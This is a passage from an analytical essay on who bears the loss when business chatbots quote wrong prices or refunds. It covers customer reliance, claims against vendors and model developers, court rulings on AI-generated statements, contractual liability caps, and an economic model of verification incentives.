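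Other customers want a particular answer rather than the correct one. Someone might tell the chatbot to agree with everything, as the user who asked for a one-dollar Tahoe did. Another might ask about the return period five times, get 14 days four times and 60 days once, and keep a screenshot of the 60-day answer. That customer has seen strong evidence that 60 days is wrong. The fairest test is whether the customer was honestly trying to find out the figure. The wording of the questions is evidence of that, and a company that stores its chats can easily show what the customer typed.

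This test doesn't suit an injunction, because a court can grant one even if no customer was misled. If a consumer association gets the AI to give a false answer, the court should ask whether ordinary customers are likely to get the same answer. An answer that appears only after ten minutes of persistent prompting is poor evidence that they are.

### Should customers have to check anything?

There is a serious case for giving customers some duty to check. A customer about to spend £5,000 because of one figure knows how much depends on it, and may need only a minute to look it up. If the law compensates that customer in full even without a check, it removes a reason to check, and more careful customers may pay for the compensation through higher prices. It also seems odd to treat a company that truthfully warned people its chatbot makes mistakes as if it had said nothing. Careless customers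 wouldn't have to bear the whole loss, because many legal systems let courts reduce damages when both sides were at fault.

An English court considered a similar argument about human statements in *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992). A tenant had relied on a landlord's wrong answer about a lease, and the tenant's lawyers had not asked for the older leases that would have revealed the truth. The judge accepted that a claimant's own carelessness can reduce damages for negligent misrepresentation, but he refused to reduce them because the landlord had intended the tenant to rely on the answer and the tenant did. A company that installs a chatbot to answer questions about its prices has much the same intention.

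A general duty to check would also waste a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about a price and 20 receive a wrong one. If each customer spends five minutes with the price list, together they spend 83 hours to find 20 errors. The company could have software compare each answer with the same list. A customer who must read the list anyway gains little from the chatbot. Some figures, such as the amount of a pending refund, may not appear anywhere the customer can look. Since general warnings rarely seem to change what people do, the duty would mostly move losses to customers without preventing many of them.

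A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. A court could fairly reduce the award if the customer had a specific reason to doubt the figure, the company had linked to the correct one in the same reply, and enough money was at stake to justify checking. Moffatt's award would not be reduced under this test, because he had the link but no reason to doubt the answer. The broadband customer should also recover in full, having had only the banner.

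## When does the vendor or the model's developer pay?

Suppose the broadband company accepts that its customer was entitled to move for £20. The vendor that configured the chatbot, or the developer of the language model it runs on, may have caused the mistake. The customer could sue one of these suppliers directly, but customers rarely have a good claim against them. Alternatively, the company could pay the customer and then try to recover the money under its contract with the vendor. If the loss is large, the company usually recovers only a small part of it this way.

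### Why a customer can rarely sue the supplier

The customer has no contract with the vendor or the developer, so the obvious claim is negligence. Courts in common-law countries readily award damages for injuries and damaged property, but usually not for pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that doesn't follow from either. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen digging up an English road cut the power cable to a metal factory. The factory recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned on four more batches if the power had stayed on. A wrong moving fee causes only pure economic loss.

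Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the classic reason for limiting who can sue over careless misstatements in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless auditors. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Model developers are an extreme example of this problem, since thousands of companies may use one model to answer millions of people the developer knows nothing about.

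The main exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the basis for English claims of negligent misrepresentation where there is no contract. An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's clients was creditworthy, relied on the favourable answer, and lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it. The agency's claim failed because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

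A broadband company that answers customers under its own name has plainly taken on that responsibility, but its vendor probably hasn't, because customers see only the company's logo and may never learn who built the chatbot. The vendor does know, however, that the chatbot will quote moving fees to people deciding whether to sign up. American courts can allow a claim by a limited group of people whom a supplier of information intends to guide, so a customer there might have a viable claim against the vendor. The argument is much weaker against a developer that rents the same model to a bank, a hospital and a games studio.

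*Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994) raises a further difficulty. Lord Goff observed that the owner of a building can't ordinarily sue a subcontractor over poor work, because the parties have arranged their contracts so that the subcontractor answers to the builder and the builder to the owner. Chatbot suppliers have arranged their contracts in the same way.

The Supreme Court of Canada applied similar reasoning in 2020, by five votes to four. Sandwich-shop franchisees had lost sales after a supplier recalled its meat, which they bought under arrangements made by their franchisor. The majority rejected their claim against the supplier, partly because businesses can protect themselves by contract. That reason is weaker for consumers, because a broadband customer can't negotiate such protection. But the customer usually has a claim against the broadband company, so the rule hurts the customer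 mainly when the company is insolvent or has a defence of its own.

The result is much the same under German law. Section 823 of the Civil Code protects life, health, freedom, property and certain other rights, but purely financial loss doesn't infringe any of them. The customer would have to show that the supplier caused the loss deliberately or broke a law meant to protect people in the customer's position.

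Consumer statutes avoid the problem of economic loss, but the customer must still show that the supplier itself misled them. In *Google v ACCC* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that Google had not misled anyone by displaying advertisers' false sponsored links, because ordinary users would understand that the advertisers were making the claims. A vendor could similarly argue that customers understand a chatbot's answers as the shop's claims. That argument would be weaker than Google's, because the vendor's software composes the chatbot's answers, whereas advertisers wrote the sponsored links themselves.

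The rule on economic loss can also prevent the broadband company from recovering part of its loss from the vendor, except through their contract. Under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the company can claim a contribution from anyone else who is liable to the customer for the same damage. If the vendor isn't liable to the customer, the company can't claim a contribution from it under the Act.

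### The new Product Liability Directive does not cover lost money

Product liability might offer a stronger claim against the vendor or developer, because the maker of a defective product has to pay even if it was careful. The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

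But the new directive doesn't help the broadband customer. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It covers lost money only if the loss results from one of these, such as wages lost because of an injury. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself.

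The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court might treat a chatbot that states a dangerous dose differently, because a chatbot is software as well as a source of information, but that wouldn't affect a claim over a wrong price.

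The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Even if adopted, the directive would have done little for customers given wrong figures, because it left each country to decide which losses qualify for compensation.

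### What courts have held about general AI services

No court appears to have ordered a model developer to compensate another company's customer for a wrong figure. The closest rulings concern AI services that developers offer directly to the public, and most of the claimants sued over damage to their reputations.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued the most detailed of these on 28 May (case 26 O 869/26). It barred Google from repeating false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the publisher's online shop, and the AI summary for that search said the business was known for dubious practices. The summary had confused the publishers with unconnected firms. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers.

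Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The judges held that the summary was Google's own content because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also have compared the summary with the linked pages, but did not, even after the publishers complained. The judges added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since the linked websites had not made the false claims.

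The ruling is less useful to a customer who acted on a wrong price. The publishers relied on a company's right to its reputation, which German law protects much as it protects property, and they could get an injunction without proving fault. The customer has lost only money and would want damages.

The ruling is also a preliminary injunction. Unless Google accepts it as final, a court would have to review the matter in ordinary proceedings, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). There appears to have been no decision on an appeal by early December.

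Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a claim by a perfume company whose brands appeared in Google's AI answers alongside cheaper imitations. The company argued that Google was using its trade marks, but the court found that Google was only providing the technical means of presenting content from other websites, not using the marks in its own commercial communication.

Law firms disagree about how far the two decisions conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the courts view a search operator's role in markedly different ways and that the Berlin approach is more realistic. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) considers the decisions compatible, because the Berlin answers largely stayed within the search results while the Munich summary added claims of its own. SKW Schwarz's reading seems better,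 especially because trade mark law has its own test for when a company uses a sign.

Both courts asked how a reasonable user would understand the answer. A user who asks a broadband company's chatbot about moving fees will take the reply as coming from that company, whoever trained the model. The Munich court's reasoning therefore supports holding the deployer responsible. Google lost because it offered the AI to its own users, and the court did not have to consider a developer that only supplies its model to other companies.

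A different Munich judgment gives a customer slightly stronger grounds for a claim against a developer. In November 2025 the court held that the operators of a language model were liable when its output infringed copyright, because they controlled that output. According to Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt. The defendant, OpenAI, ran both the model and the chat service, so the judgment, which is under appeal, does not settle who controls an answer after a deployer has added its own instructions and price list.

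American courts have been more cautious. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, dismissed the case on 19 May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, lists three independent grounds for the dismissal: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not prove any recoverable damages.

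A customer suing a developer over a wrong price would face similar difficulties with reliance, fault and loss. But the journalist's position was unusual. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had been warned repeatedly, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. A broadband customer who believes the £20 quote and signs up has a much stronger argument that they relied on it.

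The Munich judges were less persuaded by the argument that users know they should check. They reasoned that a false statement doesn't become harmless just because a reader could disprove it with further research, and that Google's summary contained no indication that it might be unreliable. TCI Law notes that Google now puts a small grey warning at the end of its summaries, but doubts this would be enough.

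*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could produce a more useful American ruling because the claimant says it can show exactly what the false answers cost. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, sued in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers said they had cancelled after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company. No such lawsuit existed. One cancelled contract was worth $150,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

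In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline to move it to federal court. No ruling on liability appears to have followed. Even if Wolf River wins, its customers, who acted on the false answer, would receive nothing because the lawsuit concerns harm to the company.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has also sued Google over false accusations generated by its former chatbot, Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge allowed the claims to proceed in July, relying on ordinary defamation law and leaving the new questions about AI for later.

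### What the supply contracts cover

A company that has already paid its customers has an advantage over them because it has a contract with the vendor. To recover the money, it has to show that the vendor broke the contract, that the contract covers this kind of loss, and that the loss is below any cap. Vendors write their standard terms to make each of these hard to show.

The first difficulty is that a wrong answer may not break the contract. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, did not guarantee accurate output. Anthropic's terms made the customer responsible for deciding whether a person should review the output, and required the customer to tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A deployer that builds directly on Anthropic's model may therefore have to display a warning that, as the last section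 showed, does little to protect it from its users' claims.

The standard terms also excluded indirect losses and lost profits. A vendor can argue that compensation paid to a deployer's customers is an indirect loss. Courts decide this partly by asking whether the loss was a natural result of the breach. If a vendor supplies a chatbot specifically to quote fees, refunds to customers it misquoted seem to be a natural result, but a careful deployer would want the contract to list them as recoverable.

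Both developers generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software and chatbots, has long had a similar cap in its main services agreement. Zendesk explains in the agreement that subscriptions would cost substantially more if it accepted further liability.

In the best-known promises of compensation, called indemnities, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, and to pay the resulting damages. These indemnities help a company whose chatbot reproduces a song, but not one whose chatbot misquotes a fare. The distinction makes some sense, because the developer chose the training data, which the deployer can't inspect, while the deployer knows its own fares.

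An indemnity can also protect the developer at the customer's expense. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required the customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims over applications the customer had built. Even if a misled passenger had won a lawsuit against OpenAI over an airline's chatbot, the airline might have had to pay.

Large banks and retailers can often negotiate better terms, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce a liability cap. In the most relevant English case, *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a council set a local tax too low because an error in the software it had bought to run the tax overstated the population by 2,966 people. The contract limited the supplier's liability to £100,000. The trial judge found that limit unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and awarded about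 £1.3 million. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages because the council could collect some of the missing money from taxpayers the following year, but it agreed that the cap did not apply.

Courts sometimes enforce clauses that limit a software vendor's liability. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a mail-order business claimed £5.5 million over failed software for which it had paid about £105,000. The Court of Appeal upheld a clause limiting the claim to the price paid, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also usually doesn't apply to contracts validly governed by foreign law, as contracts with American developers often are.

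American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, except in cases such as deliberate wrongdoing. German courts are stricter. They review standard terms even between businesses, and rarely let a supplier limit its liability for breaking an essential duty to less than the typical foreseeable loss. In Germany, the deployer would still have to show that accurate prices were part of what the vendor had promised.

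### A £300,000 error under a £50,000 cap

Suppose the broadband company paid its vendor £50,000 over the past year, and the vendor passed £5,000 of that to the model developer. The vendor then carelessly connects the chatbot to an old price list. Over several months, 3,000 existing customers who are moving house read in the chat that the move costs £20, order it, and are billed £120. All of them would have ordered it at the full price. The company refunds each customer £100, for a total of £300,000.

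If the contract covers this kind of loss, the company recovers £50,000 from the vendor and bears the remaining £250,000, or 83% of the total. If a court decides that the refunds are indirect losses, the company recovers nothing.

If the price list was correct and the model misread it, the company would probably do worse. The vendor can say it did its own job properly and never promised the model would be accurate. Even if the vendor had to pay, it could recover no more than £5,000 from the developer, less than 2% of the loss.

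Because of the cap, the vendor pays £100 for each of the first 500 refunds and nothing for the remaining 2,500. Once it reaches the cap, it gains nothing under the contract by fixing the error sooner, although it may do so to keep the client.

From the vendor's side, the cap looks more reasonable. Suppose the vendor made the same mistake for 200 similar clients, who together pay it £10 million a year. It would owe up to £10 million even with the cap, and £60 million without it. A vendor that accepted the full risk would have to charge far more or buy a lot of insurance, and some clients with little at stake would prefer a cheaper chatbot with the cap.

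### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Who that is depends on why the figure was wrong. The deployer is best able to keep its price list up to date, and the vendor is best able to make sure the chatbot looks up the right customer's order. Only the developer can retrain a model that guesses when it has no answer.

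The case for making developers pay rests on that last kind of error. Suppose 10,000 companies use a model and each loses £1,000 a year because the model guesses. A £3 million improvement that stopped the guessing would save them £10 million in the first year, but no single company would pay for it. If the developer owes them nothing for the errors, it gains from the improvement only if customers notice and choose its model.

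In theory, the companies could get the same result by paying the developer a little more for a contractual guarantee, but most are too small to negotiate one. A guarantee would also be hard to enforce, because the developer could blame each error on the deployer's documents or the vendor's instructions.

Better records might help show who is at fault. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using the log of an interaction as the main evidence of where it went wrong. The paper is mainly about dividing liability between a system's user and its developer, but the method would suit a shop's chatbot. If the log shows that the chatbot retrieved the correct fee of £120 and then wrote £20, the model probably caused the error. If the log shows that the chatbot retrieved an old price list, the developer has a good defence. Yao would also expect developers to build systems that keep such logs and check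 their work while running.

The case for leaving liability with the deployer is that it knows the correct answer. A developer can't tell that £20 is wrong for this company, but the company can check the figure against its own price list before the customer sees it. That check catches the error whether it came from the model, the search or the vendor's settings. A deployer that could pass on every loss would also have less reason to keep the list current or to choose a good vendor.

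Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, worry that if companies could escape responsibility by using AI, they would have a reason to replace human staff with it even when it makes more mistakes. Schneier and Sanders would hold the organisation that deploys an AI system responsible for it, and accept that some uses would then stop being profitable.

For prices, fees and refund periods, the deployer's advantage seems decisive, so it should owe the customer the full amount. The customer shouldn't have to work out which supplier caused the error. It is harder to decide how much the deployer should be able to recover from its suppliers. If a vendor connects the wrong price list and its liability is capped at one year's fees, the deployer bears most of the loss. The deployer may have had no part in the mistake, although it could have found the error by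 testing a few quotes.

A developer has the weakest claim to protection from liability when it knows about a fault that its customers can't detect. Suppose an update makes a model drop minus signs from account balances, and the developer learns of this but doesn't warn the banks that use the model. No bank could reasonably have planned for that error, and the developer could have prevented most of the loss by emailing the banks a warning.

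Two bills before the US Congress in 2026 would shift liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would avoid the main obstacle to a customer suing the developer directly. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting this liability in their contracts with deployers. A customer would still have to prove a defect, and one wrong price from a model that is usually right would be weak evidence of one.

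Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or financial advisers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. The bill would therefore matter if a financial adviser passed on a wrong figure from an AI system, but probably not if a bank's chatbot gave the figure directly to a customer. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

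## How much checking does liability make worthwhile for the company?

Checking a chatbot's figures is worthwhile for the company only if it saves the company more than it costs. Checks reduce customers' losses, but the company saves money only on the losses it would otherwise have had to cover. The fraction of the loss from wrong figures that the company ends up paying is its internalised share. The company has as much reason to check as its customers would in its place if this share is 100%, but even a very cheap check can lose the company money if the share is near zero.

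### The basic calculation

Economists usually analyse accidents by adding the cost of precautions to the cost of the accidents that still happen. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the sum as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. The best level of care for society minimises this sum. Someone who must pay *h* after every accident faces the same sum and chooses the same level of care.

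A company with a chatbot has many small accidents. If *N* is the number of chats, *e*(*x*) the error rate, *L* the average loss per error and *s* the internalised share, then:

- society's cost is *x* + *N* × *e*(*x*) × *L*; and
- the company's cost is *x* + *s* × *N* × *e*(*x*) × *L*.

In an example with invented figures, a chatbot handles a million chats a year. One chat in a hundred contains a wrong figure, which costs the customer $40 on average, so customers lose $400,000 a year. For $20,000 a year, the company can have software compare every figure with its records before the customer sees it. This cuts the error rate to 0.2% and the loss to $80,000. The check prevents $320,000 of loss, sixteen times what it costs. The company gains only if it would otherwise have paid more than $20,000 of that $320,000, that is, if its internalised share exceeds 6.25%.

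That is a low threshold, but further checks usually achieve less for the money. If employees also review unusual answers, the company spends another $30,000, the error rate falls to 0.05%, and customers' losses fall by a further $60,000. The review still saves twice what it costs, but the company gains from it only if its share of the losses exceeds 50%. The table shows what the company would spend in total each year on checks and compensation.

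| Internalised share | No check | Software check | Software check and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $24,000 | $51,000 |
| 20% | $80,000 | $36,000 | $54,000 |
| 100% | $400,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |

A company that bears 5% of the loss does best by checking nothing. One that bears 20% buys the software but not the review, and only a company that bears most of the loss buys both.

### Why the company pays only part of the loss

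To be compensated, a customer has to notice the error, complain, and persuade the company or a court to pay, and some claims are lost at each step. If half of the affected customers notice, half of those complain, and half of the complaints lead to full compensation, the internalised share (the part of customers' losses that the company bears) is 12.5%.

*Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025), carried out for the CMA, provides reasonable British data on what people do after they notice a problem. Respondents were asked about everything that had gone wrong with their purchases over a year. The median loss was £32, including the value of the time spent on the problem. People acted on 78% of the problems, usually by contacting the seller. They used a dispute resolution service for 5% of the problems they acted on and took legal action over 1%, so fewer than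 one noticed problem in a hundred led to a legal claim.

Misleading information was harder to put right than most problems. Customers acted on it in 83% of cases, but only 37% of cases ended with the customer getting what they had asked for or other compensation, compared with 54% of cases without misleading information. A voucher could count as compensation, so the company may have covered less of the loss than these percentages suggest.

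People claim less often when they have to realise for themselves that they are owed something. British rail passengers are entitled to compensation after a long enough delay, which is hard to miss. The Department for Transport's *Rail Delays and Compensation 2025* (2025) surveyed 4,775 eligible passengers. Only 45% had claimed compensation or received it automatically. The share ranged from 32% for tickets under £10 to 55% for tickets of £50 or more. Another 24% had never thought of claiming, 23% believed they couldn't, and 8% knew they could but chose not to.

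The 78% in the first survey probably overstates how many customers would take action over a chatbot error, because people tend to remember the problems they complained about and the survey counted asking a friend for help as action. The rail figure seems closer for a loss of a few pounds, although a customer who feels cheated may pursue the loss more readily than a passenger whose train was late.

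Neither survey can count losses that customers never discover. CTSI, the professional body for trading standards officers, warns that total consumer losses are probably much larger for this reason. In the example, if 37% of noticed errors led to full compensation, the company would gain from the software check only if more than 17% of the affected customers noticed. If half noticed, its share of the losses would be 18.5%, enough to justify the software but far below the 50% needed to justify the review.

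Companies can keep their share of the loss low by settling with customers who complain. If 300 of the 10,000 affected customers complain and the company refunds each of them $40, it pays $12,000, or 3% of the loss. The other 9,700 learn nothing from the settlement. The economist Joshua Gans wrote that Air Canada's C$812.02 bill in *Moffatt* was far too low given what the dispute had cost, and advised companies to be reasonable with customers before a case reaches court. This advice is good for the company and the complainant, but early refunds also make it cheaper for the company to leave the chatbot as it is.

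Complaints cost the company more than the refund. If a fifth of the affected customers complain, and each complaint costs $40 in compensation and $15 in staff time, the company loses an average of $11 per error. That is 27.5% of the customer's loss, compared with 20% for compensation alone. Lost customers and bad publicity add to this, as BMW Toronto found. These costs give the company the same reason to check as legal liability does, but they too depend on somebody noticing the error.

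Courts sometimes lower the company's share of the loss by finding the customer partly at fault. In many American states, people who are mostly at fault for their own loss recover nothing. Jurors may soften that rule. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which tests how mock jurors divide fault when generative AI is involved, cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries are less likely to put the victim's fault above 50% in states with such a cut-off than in states that only reduce the award in proportion to fault.

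When another company could also prevent the error, its share of the liability matters as well as the deployer's. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a rule encourages under-investment by any party that could reduce the harm but has no exposure to it. The broadband company's vendor had no further exposure once the refunds reached its liability cap.

### Errors in the company's favour

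The company hears mostly about chatbot errors that were too generous, because customers usually notice when a promised refund doesn't arrive. A customer whom the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund may accept the answer and never find out it was wrong.

Suppose, in a variation of the example, that all 10,000 wrong answers concern a $40 booking-fee refund. Half of them promise a refund that isn't due, and the company ends up paying 40% of those, or $80,000. The other half deny a refund that is due. Only 5% of those customers find out and get their money, so the company keeps $190,000 that it owes. The company therefore gains $110,000 a year from the errors. A $20,000 check that removed 80% of both kinds of error would leave it $108,000 worse off. A check at the same price that removed 80% of only the undue promises would save it $64,000 in refunds, or $44,000 after paying for the check.

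This can happen without any manager planning it, because a company that improves its chatbot by working through complaints will fix the errors customers report, and those are disproportionately the ones that cost it money.

Overstated prices are somewhat different, because some customers will buy elsewhere. A company that knowingly keeps refunds it owes also runs a greater risk of punishment than one that makes honest mistakes. But a company can reduce that risk by not checking whether it owes refunds, unless a regulator penalises the failure to check.

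The $190,000 is not a loss to society, because the company has the money. Economists who care only about waste would count only the customer's lost time and any mistaken purchases, so they would recommend somewhat less checking than the example implies. But consumer law is also concerned with who ends up with the money, and a model that ignored this would leave out much of the law's purpose.

### Negligence and strict liability

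Under strict liability, the company pays for every wrong figure that causes a loss, however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less care than the court requires. Liability under contract law and many consumer statutes is largely strict, but a claim for negligent misrepresentation depends on fault.

Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence both lead to the right level of care if every victim recovers in full. In the example, a strictly liable company that bears all the losses buys both checks because its total cost is then $70,000, less than with any alternative. If a court requires both checks as reasonable care, a company under the negligence rule also buys them, because it then pays $50,000 and owes nothing for the remaining errors.

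When some losses go unclaimed, negligence can lead to more checking than strict liability. If the share claimed is 40%, a strictly liable company uses only the software check, for a total cost of $52,000 including compensation, because adding the review would raise the total to $58,000. Under negligence, a company that does both checks owes no compensation, so its total cost is only $50,000. This advantage disappears if customers must show that the missing review would have caught their particular error, because a company that skips the review then owes nothing for errors the review would have missed.

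In practice, a negligence rule is likely to reduce the share as well. The customer has to prove what a reasonable company would have done, and the evidence is on the company's computers. Hardly anyone would hire an expert over a $40 loss. The court also has to know how much each check costs and how many errors it prevents, whereas under strict liability the court only needs to know the loss. If the court wrongly accepts the software check as enough, companies will stop there. They will also neglect precautions that a court can't easily see, such as how promptly employees correct the price list.

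The two rules differ more in their effect on whether a company uses a chatbot at all. Suppose the chatbot saves the company $60,000 a year in staff costs, after its running costs but before any checks or compensation, and that human staff would make no errors. With both checks, the chatbot costs society $50,000 in checks and $20,000 in remaining losses, which is more than it saves. A strictly liable company that bore all the losses would not use it. Under negligence, the company pays only for the checks, so it uses the chatbot and customers bear the $20,000 of losses.

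This is the argument in Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), which separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver who is liable only for careless driving will still drive too much, because they don't pay for accidents that happen despite their care. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) objects to courts reserving strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and unusual, since a common activity can cause just as much harm. The law has often moved the other way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says American product liability is strict in name but has drifted towards a negligence standard for faulty designs and missing warnings.

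Strict liability restrains chatbot use only if most losses lead to claims. If 20% do, the strictly liable company pays $36,000 for the software check and compensation, so it uses the chatbot and keeps $24,000 of the savings. The number of customers who claim can therefore matter more than the choice between the two rules.

### Fines, group actions and injunctions

A fine can make checking worthwhile even if no customer makes a claim. If the company has a 2% chance each year of a $2 million fine, its expected cost is $40,000 a year. A check that cuts both the errors and the chance of a fine by 80% saves it $32,000 a year, more than the software costs. A fine that applies regardless of care works like strict liability and also discourages marginal uses of chatbots. If the regulator spares companies with good procedures, the fine works more like negligence liability.

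The calculation holds only if a company that makes fewer errors is less likely to be fined. A regulator that picks its cases from complaints gives companies a reason to reduce complaints, which they can do by paying complainants quickly. If the regulator inspected stored chats, fines would depend more on the errors themselves, including wrongly denied refunds.

A group action raises the share of customers' losses that the company expects to bear, because it recovers money for people who would never have claimed alone. A 10% chance that a consumer association recovers 90% of the year's losses adds about nine percentage points to that share, which is enough by itself to justify the software check. Whether a group action affects the decision to use the chatbot depends on the underlying liability rule, because a group claim for negligence still fails against a careful company. As with fines,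 the action has to reach people who don't know they lost money, and one that requires each customer to sign up will miss most of them.

Injunctions leave the cost of past errors with customers. Until a court issues one, a company gains little from searching for unreported errors, apart from avoiding legal costs. Afterwards, it can have a very strong incentive to prevent the specific error named in the order. The clinic in Hamm faced up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition, so even an expensive filter for one word would be worth buying. If an injunction covered all wrong prices, a company whose chatbot writes its own numbers could not be sure of complying, and many would probably switch the chatbot off.

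### Raising damages to make up for missing claims

If only one wronged customer in ten recovers a $40 loss, the company pays $4 per error on average. Economists have long suggested setting damages at the loss divided by the chance of having to pay. The one customer who claims would then receive $400, and the company would pay an average of $40 per error, the full loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use this reasoning in *Punitive Damages* to argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. For this purpose, it would not matter how outrageous the conduct was.

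The principle fits undiscovered chatbot errors well, but the arithmetic assumes that the number of claims stays the same when the award rises. A customer who ignores $40 may well pursue $400. If the proportion who recover rises from 10% to 30%, the company pays an average of $120 for each $40 loss. If 20% would claim for $200, the right award is $200, because the company would then pay an average of $40 per loss. For this reason, Hylton and Miceli (2002) conclude in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that the simple multiplier doesn't work for private lawsuits, and that the best award also depends on what the extra litigation costs.

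Better conduct can also lower the chance of punishment. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds that a multiplier based on the average chance of punishment should generally be no higher than the textbook figure, and may have to be lower. A company that checks more might make fewer errors and also be less likely to be held liable for each remaining error. With multiplied damages, the lower chance of liability could push the company to check too much.

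The customers who might receive the $400 also pay for it through higher prices. Craswell (1996), in *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships*, points out that customers who dislike risk would not choose to pay more for a small chance of a large award. This is a reason to reduce the multiplier but still use one. Craswell's simulations suggest reducing it by 4% to 40%, which would lower the $400 to between $240 and $384.

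Chatbots add another problem, because a customer can try to cause the error. An award of ten times the loss would reward people who repeat a question until the answer is wrong. Courts could deny the award to anyone who wasn't honestly seeking the figure, but they would have to read many chats to identify those people.

Existing law contains rough multipliers. Some American consumer statutes double or triple damages, and expectation damages can have a similar effect. If each affected customer loses $40 by relying on a chatbot's promise of $100, and courts award the $100 to one in five of them, the company pays an average of $20 per error, or half the reliance loss. These rules aren't tied to how often customers fail to claim, so they help only by coincidence.

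Companies could also agree in advance on payments that are a multiple of the loss. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models promises by providers of expert services to pay if their human oversight of AI fails. To compensate the client on average, the promised sum must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. A deployer that could prove its vendor's fault in one error out of four would need a promise of $160 for each $40 loss. The sum can't usefully exceed what the provider can afford or what a court will enforce. English courts refuse to enforce such a sum if it is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest, and American courts tie it more closely to the loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated the model from legal sources, not actual contracts, so it is better evidence of how these limits interact than of where they lie.

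### A 2026 model of too little verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea of an internalised share to the whole economy. In their model, AI systems become cheap to use faster than people can check the results, and companies profit from using them unchecked while others bear much of the resulting loss. Each company chooses its checking effort *v*, at a cost *κ*(*v*) that rises ever more steeply. It stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it saves:

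*κ*′(*v*) = *ϑ* × (1 − *τ*) × *L* × ∂*s*/∂*V*

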